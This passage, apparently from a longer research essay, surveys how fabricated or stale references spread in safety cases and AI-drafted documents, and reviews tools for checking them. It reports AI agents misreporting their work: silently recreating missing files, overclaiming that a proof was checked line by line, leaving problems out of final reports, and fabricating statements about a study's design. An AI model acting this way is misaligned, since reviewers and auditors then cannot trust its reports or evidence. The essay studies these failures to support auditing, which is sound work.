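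Exposed documents also probably have a higher share of bad references than usual, because those with more bad references are easier to catch. Someone who checks ten random footnotes out of 492 has a 42% chance of finding a bad one if 26 are bad, but a 2% chance if only one is.

Documents about AI attract extra scrutiny because fabricated sources in them make an obvious news story, as with South Africa's policy. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of*, covered a similar case at the consulting firm KPMG. Litigation can also expose even a single bad source. In November 2026, an expert witness for Canada in a climate trial said he had used ChatGPT to help compile sources and "failed to validate one of them", according to The Energy Mix's *Expert’s Credibility Questioned After AI-Generated Sources Surface in Youth Climate Trial* (2026).

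A manufacturer's safety case may have no such readers, and those it has may be unable to check the evidence:

| Reference | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|
| Web page in an ENISA footnote | A browser |
| Journal article in South Africa's policy | The journal's archive, or a reply from its editor |
| Quotation in the Palisades petition | The cited document, and time to search it |
| Test report such as TR-88 | The manufacturer's cooperation |

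The journal editors had no stake in South Africa's policy, but a manufacturer has a strong interest in its own safety case and controls the records that would show whether TR-88 exists.

Obtaining the report may not reveal a fabrication either. The Board of Professional Engineers of Queensland's *Board v M* describes an Australian engineer who fabricated soil test reports in 2003, long before AI tools could have helped. To support footing designs for two building lots, the engineer copied the test results from another lot and changed the address and plan. Anyone who asked for the reports would have received them, and they would have appeared to support the designs. To discover from the evidence that nobody had tested the soil, a reader would have needed the other lot's report or a new test.

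## Experiments on how agents and reviewers respond to a wrong reference

A wrong reference causes harm when someone acts on it. In 2026, several experiments tested how coding agents respond to outdated instructions and missing files. The evidence on human reviewers comes mostly from code review, medicine and academic publishing, because few researchers seem to have studied the question in safety engineering.

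### Context files that contradict the code

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the code followed one convention and the context file prescribed another. In one project, the file's instruction was to report messages with `print`, but every module used Python's logging library. The projects covered 16 kinds of conflict, each in both directions so that an agent's own preference for one convention couldn't bias the result.

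Two agents, Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (running GPT-6 Sol), added a feature to each project. Each feature required four or five choices between conventions. Each agent did every project twice as normal and twice with an extra sentence in the user's own instruction file, for a total of 320 runs. The extra sentence told the agent to follow the existing code when documentation disagreed with it, and to report each inconsistency.

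Without the sentence, 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) followed the outdated file and 4.2% followed the code. With it, 91.4% followed the code.

| | Claude Code, without | Claude Code, with | Codex CLI, without | Codex CLI, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
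| Runs in which all tests passed | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 100% |

Claude Code nearly always noticed the conflict but usually followed the file anyway. One of its replies listed four modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were at fault. A maintainer who reads such a reply can at least correct the file. Codex CLI usually followed the file without mentioning the conflict. In 20 runs it also rewrote working code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

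An earlier study, *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026), found the same tendency. In 39 trials where a written standard contradicted the code, agents followed the standard on every contested decision, even when it required worse practice, such as storing money as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors. In a separate comparison, agents wrote the better form in 100% of decisions when a correct standard was present, 33% when they had only the code as an example, and 0% when the standard was outdated.

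The tendency isn't universal. In Xu and Wu's experiment, Claude Code followed the file less than half the time for two kinds of choice, one of which involved money.

*Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes similar errors in a real project, a 108,000-line multiplayer simulation that one developer built with Claude Code over 70 days. On at least two occasions, outdated specifications led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes. In one case, the agent based damage calculations on character statistics that the project had already replaced. The code looked correct, and the errors appeared only in testing. Vasilopoulos spent an estimated one to two hours a week keeping the documents current, so a project that neglects them may have more such errors.

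### Why an agent might prefer the file

Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour to how the context file and the code reach the model. Claude Code inserts the context file into a user message, with an instruction to follow it exactly. The code reaches the model only as tool output, when the model opens a file. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. The model therefore gives an outdated description in the context file priority over the code.

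The success of the extra sentence fits this account, but it also fits others, such as the model obeying whichever instruction is most specific. A stronger test would deliver the same outdated rule once as an instruction and once as tool output, which the experiment didn't do. Mohammadi and colleagues likewise say their trials can't separate the authority of a written standard from its form or the order in which the agent reads things.

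The agents may also have had a sensible reason to follow the file. A rule that contradicts the code can be a new policy that the team hasn't finished applying, as with many of the false dependency rules that Ghimire and Damian found. In such a project, Xu and Wu's sentence would make an agent spread the old practice. They couldn't observe this problem in their experiment because they made the file the outdated source in every project.

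### References to files that have moved

Following a path to a missing file usually causes an error, while following a false rule about conventions does not, so results for false rules may not hold for stale paths, or the reverse. Mehtiyev and colleagues tested three real stale paths, each from a different project. They planted 22 bugs and had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fix them with the line containing the stale path left in place, corrected or removed. Across 732 runs, no agent used an old path when the line was correct.

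| Stale reference | Used the old path, line left in place | Used the old path, line removed |
|---|---|---|
| Command for running tests | 78 of 80 runs | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of a source file | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The agents followed a reference when their task led them to it. Every task in the first project ended with running the tests, but no task in the third needed the misplaced file. Agents may also skip references they could use. Dos Santos and colleagues quote a context-file guide's warning that Claude will often ignore a path mentioned without an explanation.

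Agents fixed nearly every bug whether or not the line was stale. Sonnet averaged 7.8 tool calls per run with the stale test command and 5.8 with the corrected one.

More worrying for an auditor, the system reported the failed command as a success. The old test folder no longer existed, so the test program ran no tests and exited with an error. But the agents had passed its output through a second command to shorten it, and the system reported the success of that second command. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check of the repair therefore counted as a success without testing anything. Sonnet went on to run real tests in all 40 runs. If an agent had stopped after such a check, its log would have shown a successful test command but no test results.

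The agents mentioned the problem in their final report in only 21 of the 133 runs where they used an old path, and they never corrected the file or suggested correcting it. In one set of 20 runs, Sonnet usually discovered that the test folder was missing while checking its repair, and it mentioned this in 17 of the runs. In another set of 20, it discovered this earlier, while reproducing the bug, and never mentioned it. If an agent reports no problem, a maintainer therefore can't assume that the references work.

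Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an outdated convention file is better than leaving it in place. Mehtiyev and colleagues found that correcting paths worked better than deleting them. Deleting the stale test command did not reduce Sonnet's tool calls, since it used just as many finding its own way to test a repair.

### References to files that don't exist

Mehtiyev and colleagues chose paths whose targets had moved, so an agent could search for the new location. It recovered in 130 of the 133 runs. A fabricated reference has no target to find. The closest published test of that case is another experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues, who deleted files containing numbers that the agent needed for its task. The agent couldn't see the tests that would later score its work.

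| Model and agent | Said it was blocked | Carried on without the file | Recreated the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus in Claude Code | 8 of 8 runs | none | none |
| Claude Fable in Claude Code | 6 of 8 runs | 2 | none |
| Claude Sonnet in Claude Code | 2 of 8 runs | 6 | none |
| Claude Haiku in Claude Code | 1 of 8 runs | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5 in Codex CLI | 0 of 8 runs | 8 | none |
| GLM-5.2 in opencode | 0 of 6 runs | 6 | none |

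In total, the agent said it was blocked in 17 of 46 runs. Each model had few runs, but a further 96 runs with Haiku gave a similar rate for that model, 13.5%. When the researchers removed only some of the numbers, the finished work typically failed only the tests that depended on the missing numbers. A reviewer who sampled the rest would have found nothing wrong.

These agents needed a missing number, which isn't quite the same as following a reference to a missing document. Mohammadi and colleagues accidentally tested the second case in an early version of their comparison of standards, when they deleted the standard but left instructions in every task to reread it. They then rebuilt the experiment and reported only the new runs, so the early results remain unpublished.

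The three Haiku runs that recreated the file are the most troubling for an audit, because the reference then points to a file that exists. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes a similar case. A user asked an agent to analyse a report, and two searches failed to find it. The agent wrote its own version, labelled it a "Reconstructed Summary", saved it, and based the analysis on it. If a drafting agent did this with TR-88, the missing report on the press's stopping times, an assessor who asked for the report would receive the agent's version.

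Some agents respond better. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes an agent that had to draft a legal letter without several of the source documents. It planned to state prominently which terms it couldn't verify. But it didn't ask the other agents on its team for the missing documents, even though one agent had one of them.

Having the document doesn't guarantee that an agent will check it properly. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model reviewed a proof with a faulty step. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the step in corrected form without noting the change, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. An assessor who relies on an AI summary of a test report could likewise get a description of what such reports normally contain, and miss that this one doesn't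 support the claim that cites it.

### Two hazard tables that look the same

Engineers often record hazards in a table that lists how each part can fail and the effects of each failure. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) describes two such tables that look identical. Engineers thought through every entry in the first and used AI only to help with the formatting. An AI system wrote the second, and an engineer accepted it without searching for anything more. An assessor who sees only the tables can't tell which one the AI wrote, even by opening every reference in both.

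Siddique argues that the second engineer is likely to miss hazards because the AI draft narrows her thinking, and offers a model of the effect. Suppose a machine has 100 hazards. Working alone, the engineer would find 85, while the AI finds 65. If she starts from the AI's list, four things weaken her own search:

- The list shapes her idea of what counts as a hazard, so she considers only 80% of the possibilities.
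- She spends most of her effort checking the list, leaving 30% for her own search.
- She doubts hazards that the AI didn't find, and keeps 70% of them.
- Her managers see how fast the AI works and cut her time to 60%.

Multiplying these gives s = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.10, so her chance of finding any hazard the AI missed is about a tenth of what it was. If the AI finds a share a of the hazards, each reviewer working alone would find a share h, and k reviewers start from the AI's list, the expected share found is

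a + (1 − a) × [1 − (1 − s × h)^k]

In Siddique's model, a single reviewer who starts from the AI's analysis adds only 3 of the 35 hazards that the AI missed. Together they find 68% of the hazards, and she would have found 17 more working alone. If she completes her own analysis before asking the AI for gaps, they find about 90%.

Starting from the draft does no harm on average if the AI alone finds at least

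h × (1 − s) ÷ (1 − s × h)

of the hazards. Siddique gives this threshold as 74%, but the formula gives about 84% with these values. At 74%, the engineer and the AI together would find only 76 hazards.

Siddique acknowledges that all the values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in safety work. The result depends mainly on how many hazards the AI finds. If it found 95 of the 100, starting from its draft would beat the engineer working alone, even with all four effects. The model also assumes that the engineer is equally likely to spot any hazard the AI missed. If the missed hazards are the harder ones, she would add fewer.

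The model's assumption that matters most for references is that reviewers verify the AI's findings perfectly. They keep every real hazard the AI lists, and false entries carry no penalty. Invented accident reports and made-up reaction times therefore do no harm in the model, although checking for them would take more of the engineer's time.

The argument about identical tables doesn't depend on any of these numbers. To judge how much human thought went into a table, an assessor needs a record of who wrote each entry and what they had seen beforehand. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, makes a similar point about large software projects, where neither the agent nor the reviewer can inspect the whole system. Reviewers won't have the evidence they need unless the surrounding system records it.

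### What reviewers check

The closest experimental test of Siddique's claim about attention comes from code review. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an AI-generated review as a starting point. Those who had one concentrated on the parts of the code it flagged. They found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. This fits the idea that an AI draft directs a reviewer's search, but it doesn't show that the effect on safety engineers would be as large as Siddique's model predicts.

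In an eye-tracking study, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), 12 participants (37.5%) applied different criteria to code labelled as AI-written. Those who trusted AI more tended to look for poor style, while those who trusted it less looked for errors in logic. The more trusting group might be more likely to miss a well-formatted reference to a nonexistent report.

Developers say they are more cautious with AI output than with code written by people. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 52.6% of respondents sometimes rely on the author's reasoning when a person wrote the pull request, while 15.0% trust AI output if the tests pass. The two questions differ, so these figures are only roughly comparable. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents produce, and 51% found it hard to spot problems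 in plausible-looking code.

Researchers often check AI-written code by running it, which wouldn't reveal a fabricated reference in a comment. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) found that 52.8% of researchers described running the code to check it, while 8.9% described consulting documentation, published work or another reference.

Only one of these experiments measured how often people look at a cited source. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot questions and rate their trust in its answers. The answers had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw random links taken from other people's questions.

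Citations increased trust even when they were random, although relevant ones increased it more. Participants checked citations in only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). A check only required hovering over the citation number to see the web address, so participants would probably have opened and read the page even less often. They trusted answers less when they checked the citations, perhaps because doubt prompted the check or because they saw an irrelevant address.

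These participants were paid two dollars and had nothing at stake, so an assessor should do better. But the 12 expert reviewers of academic papers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) also verified citations selectively. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), one expert remarked that an AI reviewer had found a fault in a paper's raw code, which a human reviewer wouldn't have opened. AI could therefore help with checks that human reviewers skip, provided it reads the file's contents.

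Medicine has better data on how people edit AI drafts. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in AI-written notes and left 14.9% of the notes untouched, though some of those may have needed no changes. *For the record*, a review of similar tools, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions may be especially hard to catch.

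A physician can compare the note with her memory of the appointment, but an assessor usually wasn't present when an engineer tested the press and must rely on the records. No published experiment appears to have given safety engineers an AI-drafted safety case with planted false references and counted how many they caught.

### What a false reference costs an audit

A fabricated reference first wastes the assessor's time, because she can stop searching only when she decides that she has looked everywhere the document could be. If she stops too early, she may accuse a manufacturer of inventing a report that is merely misfiled. If she doesn't search at all, the reference may increase her confidence in the claim, as the random links did for Ding and colleagues' participants.

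The reference can also spread to later documents. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 39 of 94 authors said they copy bibliography entries without checking them, and 13 of 75 AI users said they cite papers suggested by AI without reading them. Suppose five authors reuse the reference to TR-88 in successive safety cases, and each has a 10% chance of checking it. The chance that nobody checks it is 0.9^5, or about 59%.

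An AI system can turn its own guess into a record in the same way, by saving an unchecked conclusion and retrieving it later as data. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tested part of this process. Claude Opus 5 had to give the colour code assigned to an item, or abstain if it had no sufficient basis for an answer. Bronder planted a false code in different places in the conversation:

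| Where the false code appeared | Trials in which the model gave it |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 of 24 |
| In an earlier statement by the model | 0 of 22 |
| In a record returned by a tool | 14 of 24 |
| In a tool record marked "unchecked" | 15 of 24 |

When Bronder repeated the test with the unmarked record four days later, the rate fell to 7 of 24, so the exact rate is uncertain. In a third study, the model gave the false code almost every time, whether the code came from a tool or from ordinary text that the user had announced in advance, so the form of the record isn't the whole explanation. These results don't contradict Xu and Wu's account, because no instruction competed with the false record.

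Marking the record as unchecked didn't reduce the number of false answers. It may even have done harm, because when the record was correct, the model gave the right answer in only 3 of 12 trials with the mark, compared with 11 of 12 without it. In a separate run, Bronder gave the model a tool for checking the code against a reliable source. The model used it in all 144 conversations and never gave a false code. Bronder also changed the prompt in that run, so the tool may not be the only reason for the result.

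The task was artificial, and it was reasonable to use the only record available. An engineer who finds TR-88 in last year's safety case is in much the same position, unless she can look it up in the manufacturer's register. If she copies the reference, the manufacturer will have two safety cases that appear to confirm each other. Correcting the first will leave the error in the second, and an assessor who compares them cannot tell whether anyone ran the test.

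## Methods for checking references, and what each one misses

An engineer who checks a reference before copying it can stop an error like this from spreading. A complete check establishes that the target exists, is the right version, says what the author claims it says, and is good enough evidence for the claim. The table shows these checks applied to the comment on the retry limit and to solution node Sn12.

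| What to establish | Comment citing record 0017 | Sn12, citing section 4 of TR-88 |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The file is in the project | TR-88 is in the manufacturer's register |
| Version | No later decision supersedes the record | TR-88 covers version 2.4, which the press runs |
| Support | The record gives a reason for three attempts | Section 4 lists stopping times under 0.3 seconds |
| Sufficiency | The reason justifies three, and still applies | The tests were numerous and realistic enough |

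A program can confirm that a cited item exists if it can search the right files. It can also compare versions, but only if someone recorded them in a form it can read. Many of the decision records described earlier had no status that a program could read.

Checking whether a reference supports a claim usually requires reading it. If a document cites record 0017 for a limit of three attempts in total, and the record gives the bank's limit of four attempts a minute, the reference is relevant but only weak evidence, because ten attempts spread over an hour would also satisfy the bank.

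A program can do more of the checking for TR-88 because it can compare numbers. If section 4 lists 20 stopping times and the slowest is 0.27 seconds, all of them meet the requirement. An engineer still has to decide whether 20 tests are enough. If one stop in ten took too long, there would still be about a 12% chance (0.9^20) that all 20 tests passed. She would also want to know whether anyone tested the press with worn parts.

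### Path checks at every code change

For each pull request, a basic program would take four steps:

1. Find every path and link in the project's comments and documents, including those the author didn't edit, because moving one file can break references anywhere.
2. Look for each target in the project as it would stand after the change.
3. Search the project's history for any missing target, to distinguish a moved file from one that never existed.
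4. Report the failures to the author.

Jarmak describes other ways a program can check files written for agents. It can recount items, run the listed commands in a clean environment, and store a fingerprint of the source behind any generated text, so that a change to the source triggers a warning. One file contained 35 review rules while its header still gave the number as 29, an error that a path check would have missed.

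It is harder to check rules about which parts of a program may depend on which others. Ghimire and Damian cite a benchmark in which ten checkers found an average of 77% of the dependencies in test code. They also cite an industrial study in which developers had removed fewer than half of the detected violations after four months. Architects in that study often changed the model of the system instead of the code.

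### The cost of false alarms

Only 42% of the missing paths that Ghimire and Damian sampled from context files were real errors. At that rate, 100 flags lead to 42 corrections and 58 needless inspections. At five minutes each, the inspections take 8 hours and 20 minutes, or about 12 minutes per error found, and nearly five of those hours are spent on false alarms. Given the sample size, the number of needless inspections could plausibly be between 50 and 65. For READMEs, where 29% of flags were real errors, it would be about 71.

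If most warnings turn out to be false, developers may start to dismiss them, including the correct ones. This may be a bigger problem than the wasted time.

Searching the history would remove most of the false alarms. Among flagged paths that had existed when the author wrote them, 94% were real errors. But a team that kept only those warnings would miss every fabricated path, since a fabricated path has no history. It would be better to block changes that break a working path and only flag the other missing paths for review.

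A program that checks dependency rules could report only new violations. Ghimire and Damian found 14 in 7,480 commits, so such a check would rarely interrupt anyone, but it would miss the rules that were already false when someone wrote them.

### Looking up published sources

A program has to search outside databases to check a published source. *CheckIfExist* (2026) presents a free tool that looks up each reference in CrossRef, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and returns a result within seconds. Many such tools come without accuracy figures. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) addresses this gap with a benchmark of 2,526 bibliography entries, some valid and some with one of 14 kinds of error.

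The table shows some of their main results, from a subset of 1,119 entries. The last column applies each false-alarm rate to a document with 400 published references, four of them bad.

| Checker | Bad entries caught | Valid entries wrongly flagged | False alarms among 396 valid references |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 47.6% | 5.0% | 20 |
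| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | 90.6% | 15.4% | 61 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | 91.1% | 70.2% | 278 |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 83.7% | 41.1% | 163 |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 189 |
| Rule-based program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 15 |

A DOI lookup misses an invented entry that has no DOI or uses a real one. GPT-5.1 caught more bad entries when it could search databases, but it also rejected more valid ones because it tended to flag an entry as soon as one search found nothing. Most models also flagged too many papers published after their training data ended.

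The best combination uses a program for the clear cases and a model for the rest. Even then, only about one flag in five would be correct in the 400-reference example. Kim and colleagues treat this result as an upper bound, because they developed the program alongside the benchmark's error types. A different checker ranks first if a real paper cited with the wrong conference doesn't count as a hallucination.

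Naser's three-database search also rejected some genuine papers. A second model searched the web for 75 citations that the program had classed as hallucinated, and classed eight of them as real. It also classed all 75 confirmed citations it checked as real, though its classifications could be wrong.

Badalova and Mayr tested five tools and attribute their limits to errors in extracting references, incomplete records, gaps in databases and inconsistent results. For similar reasons, *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), a small pilot study on dissertations, recommends that a person review each reference that fails the check before rejecting it.

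A high detection rate means little without a test on genuine references. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports a tool that rated 66 of 100 fabricated citations as likely hallucinated and 28 as partial matches. It missed the other six, each of which resembled a real paper in both title and authors. The test included no genuine citations, so a tool that flagged everything would have caught all 100.

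None of these tools can check TR-88, which only the manufacturer's own register would list.

### Fixing the version

A path gives a file's location but not the version the author read. An author can add a commit identifier, which points to one saved state of the project. The maintainer can then open record 0017 as it stood when her colleague cited it, even if someone has since moved or edited the file. But the link still opens the old record after the team has replaced the decision, so a program also needs to look for a newer version.

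For files outside a code repository, a hash does a similar job. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. If TR-88 includes the hash of the software under test, a program can compare it with the hash of the software in the press. A report on version 2.3 would fail that check.

A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash, but a fabricated report can have a matching hash too. The check is stronger if the test equipment records the hash when the test ends, because someone who invents a report later would also have to forge that record.

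Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gives an example of records that were unchanged but faulty. The study tested six AI models on questions about financial documents and stored the results under a list of hashes. A program could reproduce every table exactly, but a later review found that two of the 41 questions were defective. The marking scheme for a third required a detail the question hadn't asked for, which favoured the three models that happened to mention it.

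### Choosing only from stored evidence

A drafting tool can't invent a report if it can only choose from a fixed list of reports. *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (Ramakrishna, Hartsell and colleagues, 2020) describes such a tool, designed before language models were widely used for this work. Its example is emergency braking in a small remote-control car that follows another car.

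Engineers first fill an evidence store, a table that lists claims about each component, the kind of test behind each claim and the assumptions it depends on. The tool then works down from the main safety claim using three operations:

- Seal: search the store for evidence that directly supports a claim, and end that branch if there is enough.
- Expand: if there isn't, use the car's design to split the claim into claims about the parts involved.
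- Link: reuse evidence that the tool has already found for another branch.

If a claim still lacks sufficient evidence, the tool marks it as "orphaned" and stops. For the press, this would leave a visible gap where a language model might have cited a nonexistent TR-89.

Engineers still have to connect each item of evidence to the right component and decide whether that evidence is sufficient. Ramakrishna and colleagues worked through one example and reported no error rate.

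Their scoring method also shows how real evidence can lead to a misleading conclusion. Experts give each item of evidence a confidence score. A claim that rests on several others takes their lowest score if AND joins them and their highest if OR does. The braking example uses OR to join the situations where the leading car is stopped and where it is moving. If these scored 0.8 and 0.5, the braking claim would receive 0.8, although the car must brake safely in both.

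A store doesn't prevent irrelevant citations either, as Miyai and colleagues found with a writing agent that could cite only verified papers.

### Tying each statement to a source

Some 2026 designs attach a source to each statement instead of to a whole document. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "source-linked safety item" for medical devices. Each item contains a suggested statement, its source documents and their versions, the assumptions behind it, any warnings about weak support, and the reviewer's decision and the reason for it.

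In their example, engineers change how an infusion pump detects a blockage. The model generates a possible hazard, in which a late alarm could leave a patient with too little of a drug, and links it to a software requirement, an earlier analysis, a test and a complaint. The system flags the hazard as a possible duplicate. The reviewer merges it with an existing entry but notes that the change adds a new cause.

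An auditor could see from such a record what the reviewer decided and why, which a finished hazard table doesn't show. But Gangopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that the automated checks "cannot prove correctness". They haven't yet evaluated the design, but they plan to measure unsupported claims and review time, and to compare the full system with simpler ones.

*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) tests a system in which a small language model writes a hazard scenario that leads to a chosen outcome, such as a declared emergency. The system then links the scenario to the most similar of 1,993 real incident reports that the researchers had kept out of the model's prompts. The links show that something similar has happened, but not where the scenario came from.

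In the best configuration, 13% of the outputs were invalid, for example because they gave a different outcome from the one requested. In a second version, another algorithm supplied the structured facts, which ruled out invalid ones by construction. The researchers measured similarity by shared factors, such as the weather and the phase of flight. On average, a scenario and its closest report shared only 46% of their combined factors. No aviation experts rated the scenarios, so if an engineer copied one of these links into a hazard log, a reader could mistake a loosely similar incident for direct evidence.

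Sánchez distinguishes a citation, which is a pointer the model supplies, from a receipt, which a third party can verify against a stored file. The six models in that study answered 83% to 89% of questions correctly when they had only the relevant documents, and 68% to 81% when they had to search the whole collection. In the harder condition, they gave 72% of their wrong answers a confidence of at least 80 out of 100. A provisional re-marking that accepted more answers reduced this share to about half. Either way, a reviewer who checked only the low-confidence answers would miss many errors.

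While helping prepare the paper, Anthropic's Fable 5 presented accurate tables alongside three false statements about the study's design. After Sánchez checked the files and challenged the model, it replied, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." This is a single incident, and the study didn't test whether receipts would have prevented it.

Sánchez adds that a receipt is useless if the reader can't open the file. The transcript of this incident is available only to reviewers on request, so most readers can't check it.

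### AI review of safety cases

An AI reviewer might open every document that a safety case cites, which human reviewers often don't. Yu and colleagues had four models review four published assurance cases against four criteria from the GSN standard, with three kinds of prompt and five runs of each, for a total of 960 reviews. The models received the text of each case but not the documents it cited, so the study did not test whether they could check references against their sources.

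One researcher rated how informative, coherent and useful the reviews were, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1.95 when given step-by-step instructions and a worked example, while GPT-4o averaged 3.59 when given neither. The ratings don't measure what share of the faults each model caught, because the researchers had no complete list of faults to check the reviews against.

Some of the language models' reviews mentioned elements that weren't in the safety case, and others missed undeveloped goals or duplicate labels. In a safety case for an infusion pump, two goals were both labelled G3. Only one lacked supporting evidence, but Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both did. A short program could have found the duplicate labels and listed every goal with nothing beneath it. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes, but there is little reason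 to use a language model for these checks.

The models also flagged cited documents as problems because they had no access to them. Yu and colleagues consider these flags incorrect, since professionals working on the system would know the documents. But the documents weren't public, and a reviewer without access would have as much reason to doubt a genuine report as an invented one. Another review, by DeepSeek-R1, included the question of whether Baidu Apollo's operational testing logs covered enough to support two claims. The question is sensible, but nobody can answer it without reading the logs.

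### When one model checks another

Agreement among the models in that experiment ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The rating a safety case receives could therefore depend mostly on which model reviews it.

On factual questions, the opposite problem arises, because models tend to make mistakes on the same items. Sánchez found an average correlation of 0.43 between pairs of models in which questions they got right. Suppose two models each miss 10% of bad references. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 1%. With a correlation of 0.43, the share that both miss is

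0.1² + 0.43 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 4.9%

The provisional re-marking lowered the correlation to 0.21, which would give 2.9%. A second model still helps, but much less than it would if its errors were independent of the first model's. Automated checkers can also accept wrong answers. A human reviewed 34 answers that an automated re-marking had changed from wrong to right, and found that 4 of the changes were unjustified.

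Agreement between models can still help in checking citations of published papers. Naser found that 95.6% of works cited by at least three models were real. Agreement is probably weaker evidence for short, predictable names, such as the false package names that recurred across the models Churilov tested. Several models might produce "TR-89" because it follows TR-88.

Checking each claim separately can also miss what a document leaves out. An AI validator approved the tutorial that Gawde and colleagues examined, but a later search found that the tutorial never named the base class its example needed to compile. It also omitted a step without which some objects might not respond to touch. Both faults were omissions, so the validator had no false claim to reject.

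### When a working link hides the problem

Readers are less likely to question a reference if its link works. Suppose that 4 of a safety case's 400 references are fabricated and have broken links, and another 40 have working links to sources that don't support the claims. A link checker finds the four, and the author replaces them with sound references. The tool then reports that all 400 links work, so the document looks fully checked even though 40 references still don't support their claims.

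Reviewers have little reason to open a link that a tool has already approved, and participants in Ding and colleagues' study rarely checked citations even without such a tool.

An author can also clear a warning without fixing the problem. A drafting agent told to remove a broken link might write the missing record itself, or replace the link with a working one to another source. A program can flag a cited file that first appeared in the same change as the reference, which would catch some fabricated records. Checking whether a substitute source supports the claim is much harder to automate.

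The wording of the result matters too. A reviewer who reads "File found, contents not checked" knows that the contents still need checking, which a green tick would not show.
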